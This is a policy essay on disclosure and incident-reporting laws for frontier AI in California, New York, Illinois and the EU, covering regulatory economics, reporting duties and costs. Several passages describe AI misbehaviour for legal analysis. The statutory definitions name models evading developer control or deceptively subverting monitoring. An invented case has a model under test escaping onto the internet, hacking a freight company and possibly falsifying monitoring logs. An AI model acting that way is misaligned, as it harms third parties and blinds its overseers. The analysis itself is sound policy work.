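Under a disclosure law, the developer still decides when to release an AI system. The economics preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes giving a regulator a say in that decision. In its model, a developer can sell an AI system in two successive periods. Nobody knows how much harm the system does to society, but the harm grows with the number of users. The developer ignores most of the harm to other people and usually expects less harm than the regulator does.

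The regulator begins by comparing the expected benefit with the expected harm. If the benefit is greater, the developer may sell to everyone at once. If it isn't, the regulator allows a trial with a limited number of users, μ, and afterwards either approves a general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The trial yields useful information with probability

π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α

Here κ is the number of users that guarantees a result, and α is between 0 and 1, which means that the earliest users teach the most. If N is the population, the best size for the trial is

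μ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. Λ divides the expected gain from being able to release the system only if the trial goes well, weighted by how much the later period matters, by the net harm expected from each trial user.

As an invented example, if a tenth of the population is enough to guarantee a result, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.1, the best trial covers 2.5 percent of the population and has an even chance of producing information. A developer that ignores harm to others and expects good news has a higher Λ. If it were 0.16, the developer would choose a trial covering 6.4 percent.

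Economists usually recommend taxing harm, so that companies bear the costs they impose on others. Suppose a developer would earn 10 from releasing a system and expects it to cause 5 in harm, while the regulator expects 30. If the government taxes the harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay 5 and releases the system. A tax set in advance at the regulator's estimate of 30 would prevent the release.

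A tax works less well for choosing the size of a trial. At any given tax per user, a more optimistic developer runs a larger trial, because it expects less harm and is more confident of approval. The correct tax therefore depends on the developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe. If asked, the developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic so that it pays less. A single tax for everyone would make some trials too large and others too small.

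A limit on the number of users avoids the problem. In the model, every developer wants a larger trial than is best, so they all expand up to the limit whatever they believe. Taxing harm afterwards also works less well when a company could not pay for the damage it caused, but the limit still works in that case.

The two-stage policy has precedents. More than 50 financial regulators let companies try products on a few customers under supervision, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as evidence that developers sometimes limit a release to learn about its risks.

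The results depend on conditions that AI may not meet. If a developer cannot withdraw a system after releasing it, the regulator cannot use what a trial reveals, and the best policy is to allow or forbid the release based on its expected benefit and harm. This seems to apply to models that anyone can download and keep. A small trial may also miss what a few malicious users would do with a model once everyone had it. Because Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, a needlessly pessimistic regulator would still count as correct.

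The regulator they propose must also be able to refuse a general release, a power SB 53 does not give California. A legislature that followed their advice would adopt a substantive rule at the start and learn by applying it.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Another publication from AEI, which prefers regulating specific uses of AI, summarises the precautionary principle as "better to be safe than sorry". When a technology might do serious or irreversible damage, the principle favours strictly controlling its release even if scientists are uncertain about the outcome.

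Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, defend a moderate version. They think that policymakers should err on the side of caution, because the possibility of near-existential harm and uncertainty about what regulation would cost and achieve make ordinary cost-benefit analysis difficult. One method they consider is breakeven analysis, which calculates how likely a harm must be for a rule's benefits to match its costs. In the invented example from the previous section, that probability was 30 percent, and it would be 3 percent if the harm were ten times as large. Someone who fears a catastrophe therefore needs little evidence before acting. A report that lowered their estimate of the danger from 20 percent to 10 percent would not change the decision, because 10 percent is still above the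 3 percent threshold.

Gibson and Tang also want to keep options open. They compare regulation to an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon, as long as it monitors the results and is willing to reopen its decisions. Their approach lets a government start with cautious rules and relax them as it learns, whereas disclosure first starts with reports and adds rules later. If governments find it harder to repeal rules than to pass them, as Winter and Bullock suspect, cautious rules will tend to last too long. People who fear catastrophe may accept that risk because they consider regulating too little far worse.

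Winter and Bullock agree that the argument from catastrophe is sound in theory but doubt that it shows what governments should do. Authoritarian states would probably continue AI research if democracies restricted it, and advanced AI might help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Both points are strong objections to a ban on development but much weaker objections to a narrow rule, such as a required safety test before release, which would leave most research untouched.

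Some legislators, including Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, compare AI to national security. Governments prepare for attacks that have never happened, they argue, so they should not wait for an AI disaster before acting. But the comparison does not determine how governments should prepare. Winter and Bullock also appeal to national security in arguing for reporting duties and government expertise, and RAISE itself consists mainly of transparency requirements.

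### What each position assumes about the option

None of these writers uses the formula from the previous section, but their arguments imply values for its terms. The table gives an interpretation of each position, where d is the cost of the mandate, K the cost of rules, L the total harm, h the harm during the wait, s the detection rate and e the willingness to act.

| Position | Sets high | Sets low | Prefers |
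|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | K, and what legislators learn without a mandate | h | Waiting |
| Casper and colleagues | s with a mandate | d, and what legislators learn without a mandate | Process rules now |
| Bommasani and colleagues | s, if outsiders verify the reports | What legislators learn from companies' unverified claims | Disclosure with verification |
| Winter and Bullock | L, and K for early rules | d, and governments' present ability to act | Reporting duties and more government expertise |
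| Guerreiro and colleagues | s from a trial, and e | h, because few people use the system during the trial | A supervised trial, then approval or withdrawal |
| Gibson and Tang | L and h | K compared with L | Cautious rules that governments keep revising |

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements sooner than others. For example, comparing companies' reports with what outsiders already knew would help to decide between Rinehart's view and that of Casper and colleagues. The dispute over L is harder to settle, because both an optimist and a pessimist would expect a year or two of reports without a disaster.

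Advocates of disclosure say least about whether governments will act on what is disclosed. Casper and colleagues assume that good evidence persuades policymakers. Winter and Bullock want officials who are competent to respond, but elected politicians may not let them. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid this problem because their regulator must approve or refuse the general release once the trial is over.

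## What must developers disclose and report, and to whom?

How much legislators can learn from a disclosure law depends first on what it requires developers to disclose. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act overlaps with them but also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce those models' risks, so it is only partly a disclosure law.

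### Who must comply in California

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The threshold for a frontier model, 10^26 operations, includes computing for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross it after its original training run ends. The heavier duties depend on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a young company with fast-growing sales could release a frontier model before those duties apply to it.

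Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model that does at least one of the following:

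- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broader class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Because the losses must come from a single incident, a model that helped thousands of criminals commit separate frauds could cause well over $1 billion in damage without meeting the definition.

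### What California developers publish

A large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the precautions it then takes, its use of outside assessors, and its plans for responding to incidents. The framework must also explain how the developer manages the risks of using its own models internally and how it protects model weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine a model's responses.

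The act requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic but sets no thresholds and prescribes no precautions, so two companies can comply with very different documents. In their findings, legislators called for "standardized" reporting, but they standardized only the list of topics. This makes it harder to tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's or whether the company has just set a different threshold.

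A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their frameworks. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish alongside a model.

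A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted original for five years. The act gives no agency a routine right to read that original. The act also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith.

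### What California developers tell the state in confidence

Developers do not need a transparency report for a model they use only internally. The act counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party, but lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. For internal use, large developers must instead send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing, without needing the agency's approval.

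This duty covers only the assessments that a company has carried out, and the act sets no minimum number. But a large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and it must comply with that framework.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also report critical safety incidents. The act recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
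- harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic ...";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased ...".

If nobody has been harmed, only a case of deception can qualify. If a foreign intelligence service stole the complete weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this section unless it led to death or injury. The definition therefore excludes most near misses, which are the events a legislature could learn from before a disaster.

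The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the state must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It need not explain the cause or what the company has done to prevent another incident. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

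Members of the public can report incidents too. The agency must review the developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public-records law, on the ground that publishing them might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Office must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must send them a similar annual report on whistleblowers'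 disclosures.

The people who would decide on stricter rules are thus certain to see only as much of the state's confidential information as these two annual reports contain. If very few incidents occur, or very few companies report them, the agency may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep the companies anonymous. Legislators are even less certain to learn what is in the summaries of internal risk, because SB 53 neither requires the agency to cover them in its annual report nor expressly authorizes it to forward them to the Legislature.

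### Whistleblowers and penalties in California

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter.

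The act gives employees strong protection against retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can also award legal fees and stop the retaliation while the case continues.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The November 2026 recommendations would extend the protections to contractors and former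 employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly. Its definition includes unauthorized access to model weights that leads only to property damage or loss, and it applies to all foundation models. Employees who manage such risks can therefore be protected when they speak about an event their company has no duty to report.

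A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the act provides no civil penalty if they don't.

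### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* has the same computing-power and revenue thresholds as SB 53, and the same four kinds of critical safety incident.

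The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue that an event only became an incident when an internal investigation ended. New York also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life, and Wiley Rein notes that a developer that alerts the police under this rule must still report to the state within 72 hours.

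These reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers pay for the office in proportional shares. Large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. They must renew the statement every two years, and the office can charge $1,000 for each day it is missing. This requirement resembles a licence, but the provision does not let the office refuse a company because its model is dangerous.

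New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, which is more demanding than California's wording, although neither law sets thresholds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

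New York's office can, without a new statute, write rules that add reporting or publication requirements, including information about what a company did after an incident. It must approve any alternative to the three-month schedule for summaries of internal risk, and it may share those summaries with other government bodies. From 2028, its annual report to the governor and legislative leaders must include any changes it recommends to the law, whereas California's yearly review covers only the definitions in that state's law.

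California and New York both let their agencies accept reporting under an equivalent federal rule in place of state reporting. New York requires developers that use this option to send it copies of their federal incident reports, but California does not, so California could lose direct access to the information it passed SB 53 to obtain.

New York has stronger reporting rules but weaker protection for insiders. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts. Employees who report a danger must therefore rely on the state's general employment law.

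### Illinois's SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to enact such a law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish frameworks or hire independent auditors until 1 January 2028. Most of the disclosure duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow SB 53, and it defines a critical safety incident the same way.

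In Illinois, developers must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has occurred. Illinois left out New York's alternative of counting the 72 hours from a formal determination, but it also applies the 24-hour rule. The attorney general, who can sue a developer for reporting late, receives the report directly and at the same time as the agency.

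Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 2027, renew it every year and share the cost of administering the law. Their public risk summaries must be machine-readable, which should help outsiders compare models. The emergency agency must agree to any alternative schedule for summaries of internal risk. Like SB 53, the law protects covered employees who report dangers, and it adds the emergency agency to the authorities they may contact. It omits California's rule that the company must disprove retaliation by clear and convincing evidence.

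Illinois sets the same penalties as New York and exempts reports to the state from public-records requests. The agency's first annual report on incidents, with any recommended changes to the law, is due by 1 January 2029. These annual reports are the only account of incidents that the law guarantees legislators, who may have to wait two years after it takes effect for the first one.

### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

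Article 53 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties for developers that place general-purpose models on the European market, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model and, on request, give the documents to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from documenting the model for authorities and explaining it to those companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

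Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A developer that found its model giving expert help with a nerve agent would break Article 55 if it did nothing to reduce the risk, even if it published the finding.

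The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and other developers must use other adequate means to do so. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

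Under that chapter, developers of models with systemic risk write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, along with a report on each model around the time of its release. They need to publish summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish its framework and risk summaries, so it gives the public more information than the Code does, but gives the regulator less.

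The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. They run from the moment the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights by an outsider or by the model itself;
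- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks, then submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Reports under the Code should cover the chain of events, the harm, the developer's response, a root cause analysis, and any related patterns found through monitoring, such as data on near misses. A regulator could learn much more from this about which rules might have prevented the incident than from the short statement that California requires.

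The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could treat a missed deadline in the Code as a breach of Article 55, although missing one is not in itself an offence. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released in Europe before August 2025 into compliance.

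### The reporting duties compared

The table compares the duties to report incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
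| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Under the Code, also the chain of events, the response and the root cause |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
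| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same as California | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| Publicity | Confidential; anonymized annual report from 2027 | Confidential; anonymized annual report from 2028 | Confidential; anonymized annual report by 2029 | Confidential |
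| Maximum sanction | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One incident under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue is testing an unreleased frontier model at its California laboratory. Engineers have asked the model to look for weaknesses in a simulated corporate network, but a set-up mistake has left the test machine connected to the internet. The model breaks into a real freight company's servers and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the freight company spends $200,000 on repairs. The developer discovers this on a Monday. The case is invented, but Jefferson Public Radio reports that AI agents carried out cyberattacks on governments, banks and private companies before the November 2026 recommendations.

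SB 53 probably does not require a report. The developer has lost control of its model, but this has not caused death or bodily injury, and no one has gained unauthorized access to the model's own weights. The model did carry out a cyberattack without supervision, one of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage is far below $1 billion.

A lawyer for the state could argue that the act requires only "harm" from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, not harm that itself reaches the threshold. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally. Still, it is hard to see how the risk of a disaster has materialized when the disaster has not happened, so a developer could reasonably decide not to report.

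The answer may change if the model hid what it was doing, for example by falsifying the logs that engineers use to monitor it. The engineers had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer, so the exception for evaluations would probably not apply. But the deception is reportable only if it also demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer judges that first. If the developer decided the event qualified, it would have until the Tuesday two weeks later to report. Otherwise, the attorney general might never learn of the event unless an employee or the freight company reported it.

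New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the answer on whether to report would be the same in both. If the deception qualified, the report would be due on Thursday in both states. New York would also have to establish that the developer had developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in the state. A model that ran only in a Californian laboratory might fall outside New York's law, although the state could argue that the model was operating in New York if the freight company's servers were there.

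The original RAISE Act would probably have required a report even without any deception. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the Act counted an event as a safety incident if it suggested that a model could cause critical harm, for instance by acting autonomously when no user had asked it to. The National Law Review lists a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as another example. The developer would have had 72 hours to report the incident.

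The EU's Code has the category that best fits this case. It requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, here by Saturday. The developer could argue that a $200,000 intrusion is not serious, or that the AI Act does not apply to testing before a model reaches the European market. The second argument is weaker if the model is a new version of one already on sale, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same life cycle, which begins with the large training run. The duty to report is doubtful for a wholly new model that the company has never released in Europe.

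Now suppose the model broke into a hospital and disabled equipment that patients depend on. The American 24-hour rule seems written for such an emergency, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Unless deception was involved, SB 53 would not require the developer to warn anyone until a patient was injured or the harm became catastrophic, even if the developer could see the danger coming. The shorter reporting deadline that the governor's experts recommend would not change this, but their separate proposal to expand incident reporting might, if it covered dangerous events in which no one has yet been hurt.

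Even if the developer had no duty to report the break-in at the freight company, California's Office of Emergency Services might learn of it through the summaries of internal risk. If the developer assessed what the escape implied about its models, it would have to include that assessment in a summary, provided the test counts as "internal use", a term the act does not define. The summary could arrive up to three months later, or later still if the developer had chosen a longer schedule.

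## Are the mandates cheap, and can they be undone?

A disclosure law can serve as an option only if it costs little and legislators can later change or abandon it. California's budget papers show what the state expects to spend on SB 53. Companies' costs are harder to establish, and undoing the law could take much more than repealing it.

### What California pays

Legislative staff estimated the state's costs before the Assembly's final vote. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services might need "low millions" of dollars a year to receive and review reports, and the Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands a year to review the law's definitions. The Department of Justice would need at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hired staff to enforce the law. Planning the public computing cluster, which is unrelated to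 disclosure, would cost another $2.5 million.

Newsom's proposed budget for 2026–27 would give the Office of Emergency Services two positions and $618,000 a year to run the channels for incident reports and summaries of internal risk, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Department of Justice would get eight positions and $2.2 million, falling to $2.1 million in later years. The two items total about $2.8 million in the first year. The subcommittee's staff recommended leaving both open in March 2026, so the final amounts may differ.

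The same budget would give the emergency agency a total of 1,914 positions, including three to help cities and counties plan for evacuating pets. That programme would cost $668,000 a year, slightly more than receiving the reports on frontier AI.

Most of the proposed staff would work for the Department of Justice, which sues companies, although the emergency agency reads most of the companies' reports. An earlier version of the bill sent incident reports to the attorney general. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded in August 2025 that the department wanted eight staff and about $2 million a year to run the reporting system, review reports, investigate and enforce. Legislators then moved the incident reports to the emergency agency, but the department's proposed staff stayed at eight, and the emergency agency would get two.

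The state can save money this way, but it may learn less. In the earlier invented example, raising the mandate's cost from 2 to 3 would pay for itself if the extra spending raised the share of severe cases caught through the reports from 50 to 59 percent. Hiring a few more experts to read the reports could therefore be a better use of money than cutting the budget.

### What developers pay

California's fiscal analyses cover only public spending, and most estimates of companies' costs concern other laws. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* reports a state assessment of California's rules on automated decision-making. The state assumed that programmers at each business would need 240 to 360 hours to make the changes, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year.

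*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act as a whole could cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, and up to 17 percent of a system's total cost. The 17 percent figure dates from 2021, four years before the Code of Practice. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is closer to the subject because it estimated what an early draft of the duties for general-purpose models would cost a developer, relative to the developer's spending on computing. But it warned that data were scarce and that nobody had yet written the technical standards.

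We can learn little about SB 53 from any of these figures. Percentages are especially misleading, because a safety framework doesn't cost ten times as much to write when the model costs ten times as much to train.

As a hypothetical upper figure, suppose a large developer employs ten specialists solely to write frameworks, reports and summaries, at $500,000 a year each. They would cost $5 million a year and work about 20,000 hours, more than fifty times the highest estimate for the automated-decision rules. The $5 million would still be only about 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

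The cost of the mandates would also be small compared with the cost of the models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates, based on 2024 data, that training a model with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates in the hundreds of millions for training programmes in 2026, and projections of one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. Few companies face the cost of the mandates. EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* counts only 5 to 15 companies worldwide that come under the Code's safety chapter.

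Whether the mandates are cheap also depends on the cost of the substantive rules that legislators are putting off. In the earlier example, the mandate cost a fifteenth as much as the rules. At $5 million a year, SB 53 would match that ratio if substantive rules cost each developer $75 million a year. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in about that much in two weeks, so a mandatory test that delayed an important release by a few months might well cost as much. A rule that only required a company to secure its model weights might cost far less, particularly if the company had already secured them.

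The extra cost is lower still for companies that already publish this information. Anthropic wrote in a letter of support, reproduced in the Legislature's analysis, that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that the company and many other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. Anthropic stands to gain from a law that holds rivals to its own standard, but the companies' published frameworks support its claim about existing practice.

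The same letter warned that, without a law, competition would increasingly push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. If so, the mandate will cost developers more as that pressure grows, because it will require them to continue practices they would otherwise drop. The information it secures will also become more valuable, because companies would otherwise stop disclosing it.

For now, the costs fall most heavily on companies that previously disclosed little. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran 2025) gives the example of xAI, which drew criticism for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic content. Legislators probably also learn the most from such companies' disclosures.

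AI may eventually do much of the paperwork. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that legislators could pass rules that take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with them. Automation would lower the cost of complying with substantive rules as well as reporting requirements, so it gives legislators a reason to delay substantive rules but no special reason to choose disclosure in the meantime. Companies that can produce long reports at almost no cost may also bury important information in them.

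### Costs that budgets leave out

Developers worry about having to satisfy several states at once. When California passed SB 53, Reason Foundation warned of a growing patchwork of state rules in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. New York's bill at the time covered models that cost about $100 million to train, and some that cost as little as $5 million. A Michigan bill applied, regardless of computing power, to any company that had spent $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

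New York has since removed most of this problem. The version Governor Hochul first signed would have required developers to write a "safety and security protocol" that only partly overlapped with California's framework, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The final act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

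A developer can now write one framework for both states if it is detailed enough for New York, but it must still file incident reports with different agencies under different deadlines. The American laws now differ more from the EU's than from each other, since the EU's cover different models and define incidents differently.

Disclosure could also help spies and criminals. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected that the emergency agency would hold summaries of every large developer's internal risks. Without "ironclad safeguards", they wrote, the law "could unintentionally make us less safe". They cited a passage from Bommasani and colleagues that advises care in publishing details of specific vulnerabilities. The passage does not really apply, because only agency staff with a specific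 need to know may see the summaries, but someone could still steal them from the agency.

The agency's largest recent technology project gives some reason for concern. The agency planned to replace the state's emergency telephone system with a digital one by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. It paused the move in late 2024 after reports of lost and misrouted calls, and now expects to finish in 2030. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million. A secure inbox for a few dozen reports a year is much simpler, but its builders will need to plan for attackers who are much better equipped than usual.

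Companies could also sue, claiming that the law forces them to speak in violation of the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of another California transparency law, which made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The judges thought the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same complaint about having to report whether its model might contribute to mass deaths. California could reply that SB 53 lets companies choose their own methods and thresholds, and requires them only to disclose those choices and their test results. Even if the state won, a lawsuit would take up lawyers' time and might discourage other states from passing similar laws.

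Finally, developers may put effort into reports that no one uses. The Reason Foundation worries that summaries of internal risk, filed every quarter "even when nothing has changed", could become "bureaucratic sludge". This slightly overstates the duty, which covers only the assessments that a developer has done. Ten developers reporting every quarter would send forty summaries a year, which two officials could easily read. But the officials might not recognize a worrying summary, or notice that a company had stopped assessing a risk it used to take seriously.

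### The price of staying narrow

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, nevertheless considers SB 53 a better first step than SB 1047. It makes the option argument that the law works because it applies to few companies and prescribes no technical methods, leaving developers free to experiment while the state gathers the data it needs to write better rules.

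The narrowness came partly from opponents' demands. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to the bill by September 2025 to address the opposition's concerns. The table shows those that affect the law's costs and the information it provides.

| Provision | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
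| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Broader definition | Some kinds count only if they cause harm |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Certain employees only |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Nearly every change that reduced the burden on developers also reduced what the state or the public can learn. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) argues that the higher bar for reporting incidents lowers companies' compliance costs but may make it harder for governments to address future harms. It also notes that DeepSeek's models fell below the computing threshold, although tests by a US government centre indicated that they were far easier to hijack than comparable models from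 OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even if the law is cheap, it could therefore be worse value than one that also required the omitted audits and near-miss reports, if those contained most of what legislators needed. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules.

The Reason Foundation expects that, if the reports become formal checklists, legislators may turn to "heavier tools". Under the option argument, this would be a mistake, because empty reports show that the law is badly designed, but not whether the models are dangerous.

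### Repealing or postponing the law

California's legislators can repeal SB 53 whenever they have the votes, and they pass hundreds of bills a year. They would not have to close an institution, because the proposed budget added ten positions to two existing departments, which could find other work for the staff.

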